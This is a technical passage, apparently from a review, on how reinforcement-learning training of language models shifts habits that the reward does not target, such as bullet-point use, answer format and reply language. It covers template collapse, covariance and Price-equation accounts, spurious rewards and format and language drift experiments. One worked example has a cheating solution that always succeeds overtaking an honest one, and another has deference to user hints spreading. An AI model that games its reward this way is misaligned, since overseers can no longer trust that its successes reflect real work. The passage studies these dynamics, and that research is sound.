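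Entropy has a related blind spot, which Wang, Gui and colleagues describe in *RAGEN-v2*, a study of agents that act over several turns. Let *X* be everything the model has read before it reasons, and *Z* the reasoning it writes. The entropy of the reasoning over all inputs is

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

The mutual information *I*(*X*;*Z*) measures how much the reasoning *Z* depends on the input *X*, and *H*(*Z* | *X*) measures how much the reasoning varies when the input stays the same. Token entropy tracks only *H*(*Z* | *X*). An agent can therefore write many different texts for one puzzle but choose from the same set of texts for every other puzzle. The paper calls this template collapse.

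The researchers estimate input dependence by testing whether reasoning can be matched to the input that produced it. They take reasoning from a batch of inputs and calculate the model's probability for each text after each input in the batch. Retrieval accuracy is the share of texts that are most probable after their true input. With 64 inputs and fully generic reasoning, it would be 1/64, or about 1.6%. The calculation uses rollouts that training has already produced and needs no second model.

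In the main experiments, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on seven tasks, including box-pushing puzzles, mathematics, web shopping and programming. In a comparison of training methods, the run without their remedy lost retrieval accuracy early, while the entropy of its reasoning rose sharply. Across runs with different entropy bonuses, KL penalties and filters, one of the mutual-information measures had a modest rank correlation with task success (+0.39). The correlations for the entropy measures were between −0.11 and −0.14, too weak to help identify the better runs.

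They also found runs in which almost every output had the required format but the reasoning depended little on the input. Correct format was therefore poor evidence that the model was responding to the particular task. This resembles the case of varied wording and fixed compliance, except that agents usually need a valid format to act, so the format was probably not an unrewarded constraint.

Retrieval accuracy can't replace a compliance check either, because reasoning about the right puzzle is easy to match to its source even if it's in the wrong language. But the idea behind it suggests a useful control, changing the instruction to see whether the behaviour changes. A model that never writes lists has a compliance rate of 1 on "do not use bullet points" and 0 on "use bullet points", and only testing the second instruction would reveal that its perfect score on the first comes from habit.

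### Collapse measured over strategies

Measuring variety over kinds of behaviour instead of tokens is the approach of Huang, Xu and Li (2026) in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*. They define a strategy by the way training acts on it. Let *U*ᵢ be the gradient that would make rollout *i* more probable. The coupling between two rollouts is the inner product of their gradients,

$$K_{ij} = U_i^\top U_j$$

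which is also the basis of Li and colleagues' argument about interference. Two rollouts belong to the same strategy if their coupling is positive, so that training strengthens them together, and they have nearly the same couplings with all the other rollouts under study.

This definition does not refer to meaning, so the researchers compared it with solution methods a person would recognise. They took Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's correct solutions to problems from MATH-500, a set of competition-style questions, and had another language model label each solution's method. Solutions with the same method were much more strongly coupled than solutions with different methods.

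Huang and colleagues' central theorem is that, after an initial period, GRPO and two related algorithms, DAPO and GSPO, are very likely to concentrate nearly all the probability for a prompt on one strategy. Another theorem shows that a model needs a minimum number of usable strategies to keep its accuracy. They combine the two theorems to explain why accuracy sometimes drops abruptly late in training. They observed such drops in Qwen and Phi models under five training recipes, two of which penalized moving away from the reference model.

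The theorem about concentration is close to the claim about compliance, but the proof relies on approximations. In particular, it treats the couplings and advantages as constant while the shares of the strategies change. The experiments don't follow those shares directly either, because the researchers consider this impractical during training. They use a substitute, the Mirrored Entanglement Index, for a group of *G* rollouts:

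$$\text{MEI} = \frac{\left\lVert\sum_{i=1}^{G} v_i\right\rVert^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{G}\lVert v_i\rVert^2}$$

Here *v*ᵢ is the gradient of rollout *i*'s log-probability with respect to the model's logits. The index is 1 if the gradients are orthogonal and *G* if they are identical. The researchers set the alarm at 1.013, based on measurements on untrained models. For 16 gradients of equal length, that corresponds to an average cosine similarity of 0.013/15, or about 0.0009, so even a very slight overlap triggers the alarm. In the GRPO run they show, the index passed this level early in training, well before accuracy collapsed.

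GPQA, a set of science questions with four possible answers each, was an exception. The theorem about accuracy doesn't apply there because it requires a wide range of possible answers. Huang and colleagues also note that concentration on one strategy need not lower accuracy. Task reward can therefore remain good while behaviour narrows, so a reward curve is no better than an entropy curve at showing whether a habit has become fixed.

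One of their examples combines nearly fixed wording with varied behaviour, as the entropy bound allows. They trained a model with their own method, which prompts it to try several strategies and penalises uneven growth among them. They then sampled ten solutions to a problem about the eighth term of a geometric sequence. Three cancelled the powers before multiplying, and seven multiplied out the large numbers first. Solutions with the same strategy were more than 95% similar and differed only in minor word choices. The variation between strategies was 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, not far below the maximum of 0.25. The example shows that the pattern can occur but not how common it is, because it covers one problem and the training method was designed to preserve both strategies.

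The same case study gives a reason to distrust changes in total entropy. According to the researchers, explanatory words have little entropy and calculations have more, so entropy rose sharply when the model began to explain less and calculate more. This shift could have raised total entropy even if the model had not become less certain about anything.

A model can also put all its probability on one strategy and still vary in compliance. Bulleted and unbulleted solutions by the *n*² rule count as one strategy if they have nearly the same couplings, so compliance can vary within it. But if layout strongly affects the couplings, they are separate strategies, and concentrating on one would also fix compliance. The study did not record compliance, so it doesn't show which case is typical.

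### Measuring compliance variation during training

If a program can check a constraint, recording how compliance varies alongside entropy takes little extra work, because training already produces several rollouts per prompt. The program only has to label each rollout without passing the label to the reward function. Because the training prompts change from batch to batch, it also helps to sample responses to a fixed set of test prompts at regular intervals, using the training temperature.

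If *c* of *K* responses to a prompt comply, the estimated rate is *p̂* = *c*/*K*. The product *p̂*(1 − *p̂*) underestimates the true variation on average, by a factor of (*K* − 1)/*K*, so the corrected estimate is

$$\frac{K}{K-1}\,\hat p\,(1-\hat p)$$

For example, suppose that eight responses to each of four prompts give these counts:

| Prompt | Compliant responses | Estimated rate | Corrected variation | Mixed group |
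|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 | No |
| B | 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 | No |
| C | 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 0.286 | Yes |
| D | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | No |

The overall compliance rate is 62.5%, which gives a variance of 0.234 when the prompts are pooled. The average variance within a prompt is only 0.071, and one group in four is mixed, meaning that it has both compliant and violating rollouts. Most of the pooled variance is therefore between prompts, but GRPO compares rollouts only within a prompt. A larger group is more likely to include a rare behaviour, so the share of mixed groups is comparable only between runs with the same group size.

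A group whose rewards are all equal contributes no update, so the log should also include the share of groups in which both compliance and reward vary. Wang and colleagues recorded the number of prompts with no reward variance, which rose as their agents improved.

Average token entropy and response length also belong in that log, because the bound depends on their product. Entropy at the decision tokens, such as the first token of each line, is worth recording separately.

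Small samples can't establish that a compliance rate has reached 0 or 1. If eight out of eight responses comply, the violation rate could still be as high as 31% at the 95% confidence level, and lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 compliant responses in a row. Where the decision tokens are easy to identify, the model's probabilities are a more sensitive measure. A single calculation can reveal a 0.1% chance of a dash at the start of the response, while sampling would take about 3,000 responses to have a 95% chance of producing that dash at least once.

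## How training moves a constraint that earns no reward

When the reward function ignores a constraint, compliance can still rise or fall during training, depending on which rollouts happen to earn the reward. A log of compliance rates can record this change but not its cause. For a simplified policy, we can calculate the change exactly.

### The covariance equation

Take one prompt with compliance rate *p*. Let *r*_C be the mean reward of compliant answers and *r*_V that of violating answers, so that the average reward is *r̄* = *p* *r*_C + (1 − *p*) *r*_V. The simplest learning rule is the replicator equation, which biologists use for competing types in a population. Each answer's probability grows or shrinks in proportion to how far its reward lies above or below the average:

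$$\frac{d\pi(o)}{dt} = \eta\,\pi(o)\,[r(o) - \bar r]$$

A softmax policy with a separate logit for each answer follows this equation under the natural policy gradient. Adding up the changes over all compliant answers gives η*p*(*r*_C − *r̄*), which is η times the covariance between reward and compliance, with compliance scored as 1 or 0. Since *r*_C − *r̄* equals (1 − *p*)(*r*_C − *r*_V),

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(C, r) = \eta\,p(1-p)\,(r_C - r_V)$$

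(The entropy formula of Cui and colleagues is also a covariance, but between an answer's log-probability and the change in its logit.) GRPO uses advantages instead of raw rewards, so the difference has to be divided by the standard deviation of the reward. The result is the selective advantage *g*. In terms of the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the equation is even simpler:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \eta\,g$$

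Compliance rises if compliant answers succeed more often than the others, which makes *g* positive, and falls if they succeed less often, even though compliance itself earns no reward. Suppose half of the rollouts avoid bullet points and 40% of these are correct, compared with 60% of the bulleted ones. The reward then has a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so *g* = −0.2/0.5 = −0.4. With a learning rate of 0.1, the log-odds fall by 0.04 per step, and if *g* stays at −0.4, compliance drops to 1% after about 115 steps. Compliance falls by about one percentage point per step at first, but by only 0.04 points per step near 1%, because *p*(1 − *p*) is much smaller there.

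When obeying the constraint doesn't affect reward, *g* is zero and this learning rule leaves the compliance rate unchanged. A model that obeyed 70% of the time before training will still obey 70% of the time afterwards, however varied its outputs are. A steady compliance rate is therefore poor evidence of entropy collapse, because the rate would also stay steady without it.

### Traits that accompany correct answers

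The replicator equation is an idealisation, but a more general equation holds for any update, including one that changes shared weights. George Price derived it in 1970 for natural selection, where it gives the difference in a trait's average between parents and offspring. Soubki and colleagues apply it to language models. Let *s* be the amount of some trait in an answer, and let ω be the answer's probability after the update divided by its probability before. The average of ω is 1, since the new probabilities also add up to one. If the trait score of an answer can itself change by Δ*s*, the change in the average trait level *T* is

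$$\Delta T = \mathbb{E}[\omega(s+\Delta s)] - \mathbb{E}[s] = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

The last term is zero for compliance because updating the model doesn't change whether a given answer is bulleted, so only the covariance remains. In a small step, the replicator rule gives ω = 1 + η(*r* − *r̄*), and substituting this into the covariance recovers the equation for *p*.

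Soubki and colleagues use the term "trait hitchhiking" for the rise or fall of a trait that the reward doesn't target. Their toy policy had 512 prompts with 16 possible answers each, and a hidden quality score determined how likely each answer was to earn the reward. They gave some answers a trait that had no effect on the reward but was positively or negatively correlated with quality. Over 2,000 updates, the trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative.

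They also tested a real model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint such as "Another person suggested D", and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The share of correct hints ranged from 10% to 90% across training conditions. To measure the hints' influence, they asked the model each of 512 test questions twice, with a different wrong hint each time, and checked whether its answer changed with the hint.

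After 100 updates, models trained with hints that were correct at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. Hints had almost no influence on models trained with hints that were correct 10% or 25% of the time, or with no hints. The example question in the paper has four options, so a guess is right 25% of the time. For a small model that often gets the arithmetic wrong, following a hint that is right half the time is better than guessing. Deference to the user therefore earned no direct reward but probably affected how much reward the model got, which would explain why it spread only in some conditions.

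In a third experiment, Soubki and colleagues tracked fifteen internal features of Qwen3.5-2B-Base during 20 updates on school-level word problems. They selected the features using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into many separate features. Five were initially associated with correct answers, five with wrong answers, and five with neither. The features associated with correct answers generally became more active, and those associated with wrong answers became less active. These changes levelled off after three to five updates, while accuracy continued to improve. The five neutral features shifted temporarily in some cases but stayed close to their starting levels overall, roughly as the covariance equation predicts for a reward-neutral trait.

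In this experiment, the change calculated from the Price equation had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured change. This close fit shows that a sample of answers is enough to estimate the covariance. It isn't strong support for a theory, because the Price equation is an identity, and it doesn't show that we could have known the result in advance, because calculating ω requires the model's probabilities after the update. The researchers describe the equation as a method of accounting rather than forecasting.

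Training can make an unrewarded trait almost universal if the responses that have it earn enough reward. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) first taught Gemma 3 1B Instruct, a small model from Google, to answer as either of two characters with about equal probability. "Alice" answered questions labelled A and refused questions labelled B, while "Bob" did the opposite. The questions under the two labels were identical. The researchers then trained the model on A questions only, rewarding correct answers regardless of which name the model used. The probability of answering as Alice rose from about one half to almost 1. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions.

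The same pattern appeared when the language of reasoning, English or Chinese, replaced the names. The setup is artificial because a refusal never earns any reward, so the difference in reward was as large as the model's ability allowed. It clearly demonstrates strong selection, but it doesn't test a constraint where the reward is the same whether or not the model complies.

### Why the commoner of two equal behaviours gains

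Researchers usually train language models with ordinary gradients, and for these the neutral case is different. In a softmax policy, the ordinary gradient changes the logit of answer *i* at the rate

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \pi_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

with the learning rate set to 1. The natural gradient has no factor π*ᵢ*. That factor is what let the *n*² rule gain on the equally correct pairing method in the earlier example. If two answers *i* and *j* both have the highest reward *r*\*, the log of their probability ratio changes at the rate

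$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_j} = (\pi_i - \pi_j)(r^* - \bar r)$$

Under the natural gradient, this rate would be *r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ = 0, so the ratio between the two answers' probabilities would stay constant. The ordinary gradient instead increases the probability of the more common answer relative to the rarer one.

*Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (Geodesic, 2026) uses this equation to prove that the ratio keeps growing. Suppose *i* starts out more common than *j* and at least one other answer earns less than *r*\*. A softmax policy never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero in finite time, so the inferior answer always keeps *r̄* below *r*\*, and the second factor is positive. The first factor is positive as long as *i* is ahead. The log-ratio starts above zero and rises as long as *i* is ahead, so it can never fall to zero, and the ratio is strictly increasing.

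Geodesic credits the first proof to Barzdukas and colleagues, who work with the reciprocals *v*ᵢ = exp(−*z*ᵢ). With *Z* as the sum of exp(*z*) over all answers, each reciprocal changes at the rate −(*r*ᵢ − *r̄*)/*Z*. This is the same for two answers with equal rewards, so the difference between their reciprocals never changes. The probability ratio is then

$$\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_j} = \frac{v_j}{v_i} = 1 + \frac{v_j - v_i}{v_i}$$

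The last fraction grows because its numerator is constant and its denominator shrinks. Barzdukas and colleagues also prove that every answer with less than the highest reward eventually disappears.

An inferior answer can become more likely before it disappears, because it is common. Geodesic gives the example of an honest solution that works 80% of the time and a cheat that always works. Suppose the honest solution has a probability of 0.3, the cheat 0.1 and failing attempts 0.6. The average reward is 0.34, so the honest solution's logit rises at 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.34) = 0.138 and the cheat's at only 0.1 × (1 − 0.34) = 0.066. As the average reward approaches 0.8, the honest solution's advantage vanishes while the cheat still has an advantage of 0.2, and the cheat begins to take over. Compliance with an unrewarded constraint could similarly rise early in training and fall later, even if breaking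 the constraint earned more reward throughout.

Geodesic states that its toy models don't prove that language models behave this way. The results depend on the softmax form with separate logits, and on a single task. One of the follow-up experiments the group proposes would vary the initial share of rollouts with some reward-neutral habit and measure the effect on the final share.

### The sum of odd numbers, worked through

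To estimate how strong this self-reinforcement is, suppose that 30% of rollouts for the prompt about the first 40 odd numbers are correct without bullet points, 20% are correct with bullet points and 50% are wrong. We treat each of these three outcomes as a single answer with its own logit. Among the correct rollouts, the odds of compliance are 0.30/0.20 = 1.50.

The average reward is 0.5. In one step with a learning rate of 1, the compliant logit rises by 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and the violating one by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, while the logit for wrong answers falls by 0.25. The odds become

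$$1.50 \times e^{0.15-0.10} \approx 1.58$$

In the same step, the share of wrong answers drops from 50% to about 41%, so the model learns to solve the problem much faster than it develops a preference for either layout.

The constant difference between reciprocals makes it possible to follow the whole path without simulating it. At the start, the reciprocals can be set to 1/0.3 ≈ 3.33 for compliant answers, 1/0.2 = 5 for violating ones and 1/0.5 = 2 for wrong ones. The difference between the first two stays at 1.67. The three logit changes also add up to zero at every moment, so the product of the three reciprocals stays at 33.3. These two conditions determine the odds for any given share of wrong answers:

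| Wrong answers | Odds of compliance among correct answers | Compliant share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.50 | 60% |
| 20% | 1.88 | 65% |
| 10% | 2.25 | 69% |
| 5% | 2.74 | 73% |
| 1% | 4.79 | 83% |
| 0.1% | 12.8 | 93% |

These values are for very small steps. With steps of the size used above, the odds at 1% wrong answers are slightly lower, about 4.6 (82%). Dividing the advantages by the standard deviation of the reward changes how fast training moves along the path, but not the path.

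By the time the model is right 99% of the time, the share of correct answers that avoid bullet points has grown from 60% to about 83%, even though avoiding them earned no reward. Roughly one correct answer in six still uses them. The compliance variation among correct answers has fallen from 0.24 to 0.14.

Barzdukas and colleagues leave open how the probability finally divides between equally good answers. In this example, the constant product determines the split. As wrong answers disappear, their reciprocal grows without limit, so the reciprocal for compliant answers must shrink to zero, and the odds of compliance grow without limit. But those odds reach 99 to 1 only when about one answer in 69,000 is wrong, and training would practically have stopped long before then. At an error rate of 1%, 92% of groups of eight rollouts are entirely correct, and those groups contribute no update.

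The result also depends on what counts as one answer. If the compliant 30% were thirty different texts with a probability of 1% each, and the violating 20% were twenty such texts, every correct text would get the same push and the odds would stay at 1.50. A layout can reinforce itself only if the texts that use it share something, such as a decision token at the start of the response or the weights that determine that token.

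### Chance differences between runs

The calculation so far uses average updates, but training estimates each update from a small sample. With the starting probabilities above, correct compliant rollouts outnumber correct violating ones in 56% of groups of eight, and the two tie in 18%. In the remaining 25% there are more correct violating rollouts, so the update moves the odds towards bullet points, the opposite direction to the average update.

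More data reduces this noise. In a batch of 64 prompts with the same probabilities, violating rollouts would be ahead in total in fewer than one batch in a thousand. The larger sample helps only if the prompts share the weights that decide the layout. In the toy policy, each prompt has its own logits, so the noise does not average out across prompts.

Geodesic simulated sampled updates, starting with two equally rewarded answers that had the same probability. The average gradient would have kept the probabilities equal, but in the simulations one answer moved ahead by chance, and being sampled more often then helped it stay ahead. The final probabilities varied widely between runs with small groups and a high learning rate, and varied less with larger groups and a lower learning rate. The simulations used RLOO, which is equivalent to GRPO with one update per batch and no division by the standard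 deviation.

Two training runs with the same model, data and reward could therefore end with different compliance rates, particularly if the initial rate was close to 50%. With only one run per condition, researchers can't tell whether a difference in compliance is due to chance or to the training method.

### Forecasts for the Beam model

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the training of a 501-billion-parameter model. Before reinforcement learning, the model went through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learned to imitate example responses. The developer tried to predict which habits from that stage would become more or less common during reinforcement learning.

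It treats a behaviour and its alternatives as two options. If the behaviour occurs in a share *p* of rollouts, its mean advantage is (1 − *p*)*g*, and its logit rises by κη*p*(1 − *p*)*g* per batch, where κη is a constant for the training recipe. The logit for the alternatives falls by the same amount, so the log-odds *L* change at the rate

$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\,g\,p(1-p)$$

This equation has an extra factor *p*(1 − *p*) that the replicator equation lacks, which again comes from using ordinary gradients. The factor slows change considerably when one option is rare. In the earlier example with *g* = −0.4, compliance fell from 50% to 1% in about 115 steps. With κη = 0.1, Reflection's equation gives about 1,350 steps for the same fall, nearly half of them between 2% and 1%.

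Reflection measures *p* and *g* before the first update, using a few dozen groups of scored rollouts, and fits κη once on a completed run. It tests a related equation in which the reward itself grows in proportion to its standard deviation within groups. Across 318 training runs, the predicted gains in the various parts of the reward correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains. A simpler prediction, based only on how often at least one of several attempts succeeds, correlated at 0.46.

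The figure of 0.79 is impressive for a constant from a single run, but it concerns gains in reward, not the frequency of behaviours. For behaviours, Reflection reports that the equation correctly predicted whether a bad habit would increase or decrease under different reward functions. Reflection used these predictions to design filters and reward changes against rigid templates and unnecessary Markdown formatting, which resembles the bullet points in our example. Predicting the direction is easier than predicting the final rate, but it may be all a developer needs to choose an intervention.

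Reflection also states that behaviours with a selective advantage near zero are "frozen" at their earlier frequency. This follows from the equation, since the right-hand side is zero when *g* is zero, whatever the value of *p*. This freezing differs from that in the claim about entropy collapse, which assumes that *p* has reached 0 or 1.

Geodesic's toy model seems to contradict this, because the more common of two equally rewarded answers gains probability in it. The two results differ mainly in what they compare. Reflection's equation compares a behaviour with all its alternatives, whereas the toy model compares two successful answers while a third, unsuccessful one loses probability to both.

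Suppose that 30% of rollouts are compliant and correct, 20% violating and correct, 30% compliant and wrong, and 20% violating and wrong. Both layouts succeed half the time, so *g* is zero. Because the compliant layout is more common, its correct answers gain the most probability in the first step and its wrong answers lose the most. To first order these effects cancel, and the compliance rate stays at 60%, as Reflection's equation predicts.

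However, the success rates no longer match after this step. The logit of correct compliant answers has risen by 0.15 and that of wrong ones has fallen by 0.15, so the compliant layout's success rate is now 57.4%. For bulleted answers the changes are only 0.10, and the success rate is 55.0%. The compliant layout is more common, so it has received more training, and *g* is now positive. If training continues until 1% of answers are wrong, the odds of compliance among correct answers reach about 11, even higher than in the version with three answers.

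Training itself can thus make an initially neutral constraint non-neutral. Reflection's forecast would miss this because it uses a single measurement of *g*. But the effect depends on separate logits, which keep learning to solve problems in paragraphs from helping the model solve them in lists. In a real model, much of what it learns about odd numbers probably carries over from one layout to the other. If everything carries over, the success rates rise together, *g* stays at zero, and Reflection correctly predicts no change. Recording success rates separately for compliant and violating rollouts during training would show whether a real model is closer to full carryover or none.

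### Movement under random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) removed selective advantage altogether by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on randomly assigned rewards. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for training with correct rewards. Neither the covariance equation nor the softmax gradient predicts any average change under random rewards. If every answer has the same expected reward, all the terms *r*ᵢ − *r̄* are zero, and even the self-reinforcement in Geodesic's model stops.

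*Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect to clipping, which favours behaviours that are already common. If a token starts with a probability of 0.9, the upper limit never restrains it, but the usual lower limit, 0.8 times the starting probability, blocks further decreases once the probability falls below 0.72. Random rewards push the token up and down equally often, but when the optimiser reuses a batch, clipping removes some of the downward pushes and none of the upward ones, so the token becomes more likely on balance. For this model, the researchers identify reasoning in the style of computer code as a habit that training amplified.

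Such a bias would also apply to unrewarded constraints, since it doesn't depend on a difference in reward. But other researchers dispute that it caused the gains. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this literature, lists two rival explanations. One is contamination: the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The gains also largely disappeared on a newer competition, AIME 2025. The other explanation is that the clipping bias is too small to act as a signal, and the gains depend on how strong the model already is. The review leaves the question open, partly because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

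*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) builds on the contamination explanation, arguing that random rewards cause the model to retrieve memorised answers instead of reasoning. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) objects that its own training problems came from sources that don't appear in the published list of the model's training data. This makes contaminated training problems less likely, but the model may still have seen the test problems. The same paper argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes entropy and gives the model nothing useful to learn from. It therefore disagrees with Shao and colleagues about accuracy, but the disagreement matters less for an unrewarded habit, because a fall in entropy could also strengthen whichever habit is already common.

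Part of the gain may also come from how the researchers measured the model's accuracy before training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting accuracies reported in several papers, including this one, with official or standardised results for the same models, and found discrepancies. If a model first scores poorly because of an unsuitable prompt or answer format, training can raise its score just by changing the format. Training would still have changed an unrewarded habit, but this would be less surprising than an improvement in mathematics.

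More recent results make it harder to treat the effect as a peculiarity of Qwen models. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2, an open model, on sequences of random tokens with random rewards. When the prompt also contained an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% after 500 steps. The outcome was very different without the instruction. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The training prompts contained no actual problems, so the model can't have learned answers from them, and the instruction must have brought out behaviour it already had.

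None of these experiments measured compliance with an instruction, but a developer could use their method to study it. If compliance changes by a similar amount in repeated runs with random rewards, the cause can't be a difference in success between obeying and breaking the constraint. The developer could then compare that change with the change under the real reward to estimate how much of the latter comes from selection.

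## Which behaviour wins: experiments with answer formats and languages

A model trained with an outcome reward may settle on a habit because it's common when training starts or because it often leads to a correct answer. Most training runs can't separate these explanations, since the common habit is usually also the successful one. A few experiments come closer to separating them by tracking habits that a program can detect in the text, such as the format or language of an answer, while the reward depends on correctness.

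### Answer formats in models trained from scratch

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained their own language models, with 150 million or 1 billion parameters, so they knew which formats the models had seen. The training text contained general mathematical documents and up to three sets of worked problems, each with its own format. Solutions in TinyGSM are Python functions that all have the same name, those in OpenMathInstruct1 are code between special tags, and those in OpenMathInstruct2 are ordinary prose. The researchers classified each answer by searching for the function name or the tags, and counted everything else as prose.

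They then trained the models, mostly with PPO, using an outcome reward on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems. By the end of the first pass through the problems, a 150-million-parameter model that had seen all three formats was writing almost nothing but TinyGSM functions. Its accuracy rose most during the same period. Towards the end of training, the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts fell slightly.

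Nobody instructed these models to use a particular format, so format is only a stand-in for a constraint. The experiment shows how training selects among habits, but not how it affects a model's response to instructions.

For two of the small models, the only solutions in the pretraining data came from TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1. The first, whose data contained four copies of OpenMathInstruct1, initially used that dataset's tagged format in 62% of its answers and the TinyGSM format in 28%. Within one epoch, the TinyGSM format had become dominant. The small models were usually most accurate in this format, so accuracy mattered more than how common a format was at the start.

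Under the replicator equation, with a learning rate of 0.1, a rarer format with a constant selective advantage of 0.4 would erase a lead of 62 to 28 in 20 steps. A majority of 95% would last 74 steps and one of 99.9% would last 173. Ordinary gradients would take longer, but an early majority still gives limited protection if the model keeps sampling an alternative that works better.

The second model, which had eight copies of OpenMathInstruct1 in its pretraining data, ended up using the tagged format almost exclusively instead. It had started with a similar mix of formats, and its TinyGSM answers were again more accurate at first. Its accuracy got worse near the end of training and finished below the first model's, which Zhao and colleagues call a failure of reinforcement learning. When they repeated the training with GRPO, each model settled on the same format as before, so chance probably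 doesn't explain the results. The additional copies may have affected how quickly each format improved during training.

The larger models often ended up with different formats from the smaller ones. In a 1-billion-parameter model trained on all three formats, prose won even though it started as the rarest and was initially less accurate than TinyGSM. The researchers suggest that a larger model is better able to solve problems in prose, while a small one relies on simple code.

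### Why initial accuracy can mislead

An accuracy measured before training doesn't show how much each format will improve. It also pools all the questions, while the optimiser judges an answer against what the model achieves on the same question. Suppose that half of the questions are easy and half are hard, and that prose is 10 points more accurate than code on both kinds:

| Questions | Share of answers in code | Accuracy in code | Accuracy in prose |
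|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Hard | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| All | 50% | 70% | 50% |

Code appears 20 points better overall because the model uses it mainly on easy questions, but training would still favour prose. We don't know whether this happened in the 1-billion-parameter models, but comparing pooled accuracies can't rule it out.

Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, used a more direct test. They sorted solutions to number puzzles, long sums and competition problems into reasoning patterns, such as checking each step or checking only at the end. They gave a model the opening of a solution in one pattern and recorded how often it finished correctly. After reinforcement learning, the models shifted towards the more successful patterns. The success rates of individual patterns sometimes hardly changed, particularly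 in the number puzzles.

Chen and colleagues also analysed a simplified model that first chooses a pattern and then an answer. They proved that training can find the pattern with the highest success rate, quickly if the model reasons well at the start and slowly if it reasons poorly. This result fits most of the small models in *Echo Chamber*. Given the exceptions, it is risky to predict the winner from one early measurement, especially if success rates change during training.

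### The KL penalty and the choice of algorithm

The strength of the KL penalty affected how completely one answer format took over. Zhao and colleagues normally used a weight of 0.001, and removing the penalty gave similar results. When they raised the weight to 0.01 in PPO, the 150-million-parameter model preferred the TinyGSM format but still gave some answers in prose. Accuracy was about the same as with the lower weight, and the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts no longer fell.

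The same KL weight of 0.01 did not prevent the takeover under GRPO. Zhao and colleagues suspect this is because their PPO code subtracted the KL penalty from the reward, while their GRPO code added it to the loss as a separate term. A KL weight that preserves a less common behaviour under one algorithm may therefore not preserve it under another.

GRPO was also less stable. In one run, prose seemed about to win when the model abruptly switched to the TinyGSM format. Accuracy dropped during the switch, then recovered. So a format can lead for part of a run without becoming fixed.

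The researchers also tried expert iteration, which samples 64 answers to each problem, keeps the correct ones and fine-tunes the model on them. Each round starts again from the original model. After three rounds, the 150-million-parameter models had shifted only modestly towards one format, but they were less accurate than after PPO. Zhao and colleagues suggest that returning to the original model each time slows the loss of variety.

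### Prompts in five languages

Language is closer to a real constraint than format, because a user who writes in Ukrainian probably expects an answer in Ukrainian. In an early case of language change, DeepSeek's R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, note that penalising the mixture made the reasoning easier to read but reduced performance.

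*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) measures such changes in three small models. OLMo-2-1B was trained mainly on English text, while Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B are multilingual. The researchers translated GSM8K into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Thai and Ukrainian and trained each model separately on each translation, using GRPO and a reward for correctness. They removed the formulas from the responses and calculated what share of the remaining words was in the prompt's language. Their example prompt, a request in Korean for a step-by-step solution, doesn't name a language, so the constraint is implicit.

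Llama almost completely stopped using Ukrainian. The Ukrainian share of its words fell by 82.6 percentage points to 0.3%, while its accuracy on Ukrainian problems rose from 53.8% to 70.9%. (An appendix gives the fall as 97.6 points, but the smaller figure fits better with the initial English share of 16.0%.) Most of the switch happened between steps 100 and 250, when accuracy also rose sharply. Qwen kept using Ukrainian, which made up 98.8% of its words before training and 99.3% afterwards, and its accuracy rose only from 34.8% to 39.7%.

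The researchers trace the switch to individual rollouts. A model occasionally answers a Korean or Ukrainian prompt in English, and if the answer is correct, it earns the full reward. Suppose that two of eight rollouts are in English and both are correct, while two of the six Korean ones are correct. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. The advantages add up to +2 for the English rollouts and −2 for the Korean ones. The update therefore makes English rollouts more common in later groups.

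### How much English paid and how often it appeared

The reported results also let us estimate how attractive English was before training. The table below gives each multilingual model's English lead, which is its initial accuracy on the English problems minus its initial accuracy on the translated ones. It also gives the initial share of English words in responses to the translated problems.

| Model and prompt language | English lead before (points) | English words before | Prompt-language words after |
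|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Chinese | 18 | 8.8% | 94.1% |
| Llama, Japanese | 24 | 2.8% | 96.4% |
| Llama, Korean | 33 | 7.6% | 82.4% |
| Llama, Thai | 22 | 6.1% | 84.1% |
| Llama, Ukrainian | 26 | 16.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen, Chinese | 12 | 7.9% | 92.9% |
| Qwen, Japanese | 38 | 1.5% | 95.8% |
| Qwen, Korean | 35 | 1.2% | 94.3% |
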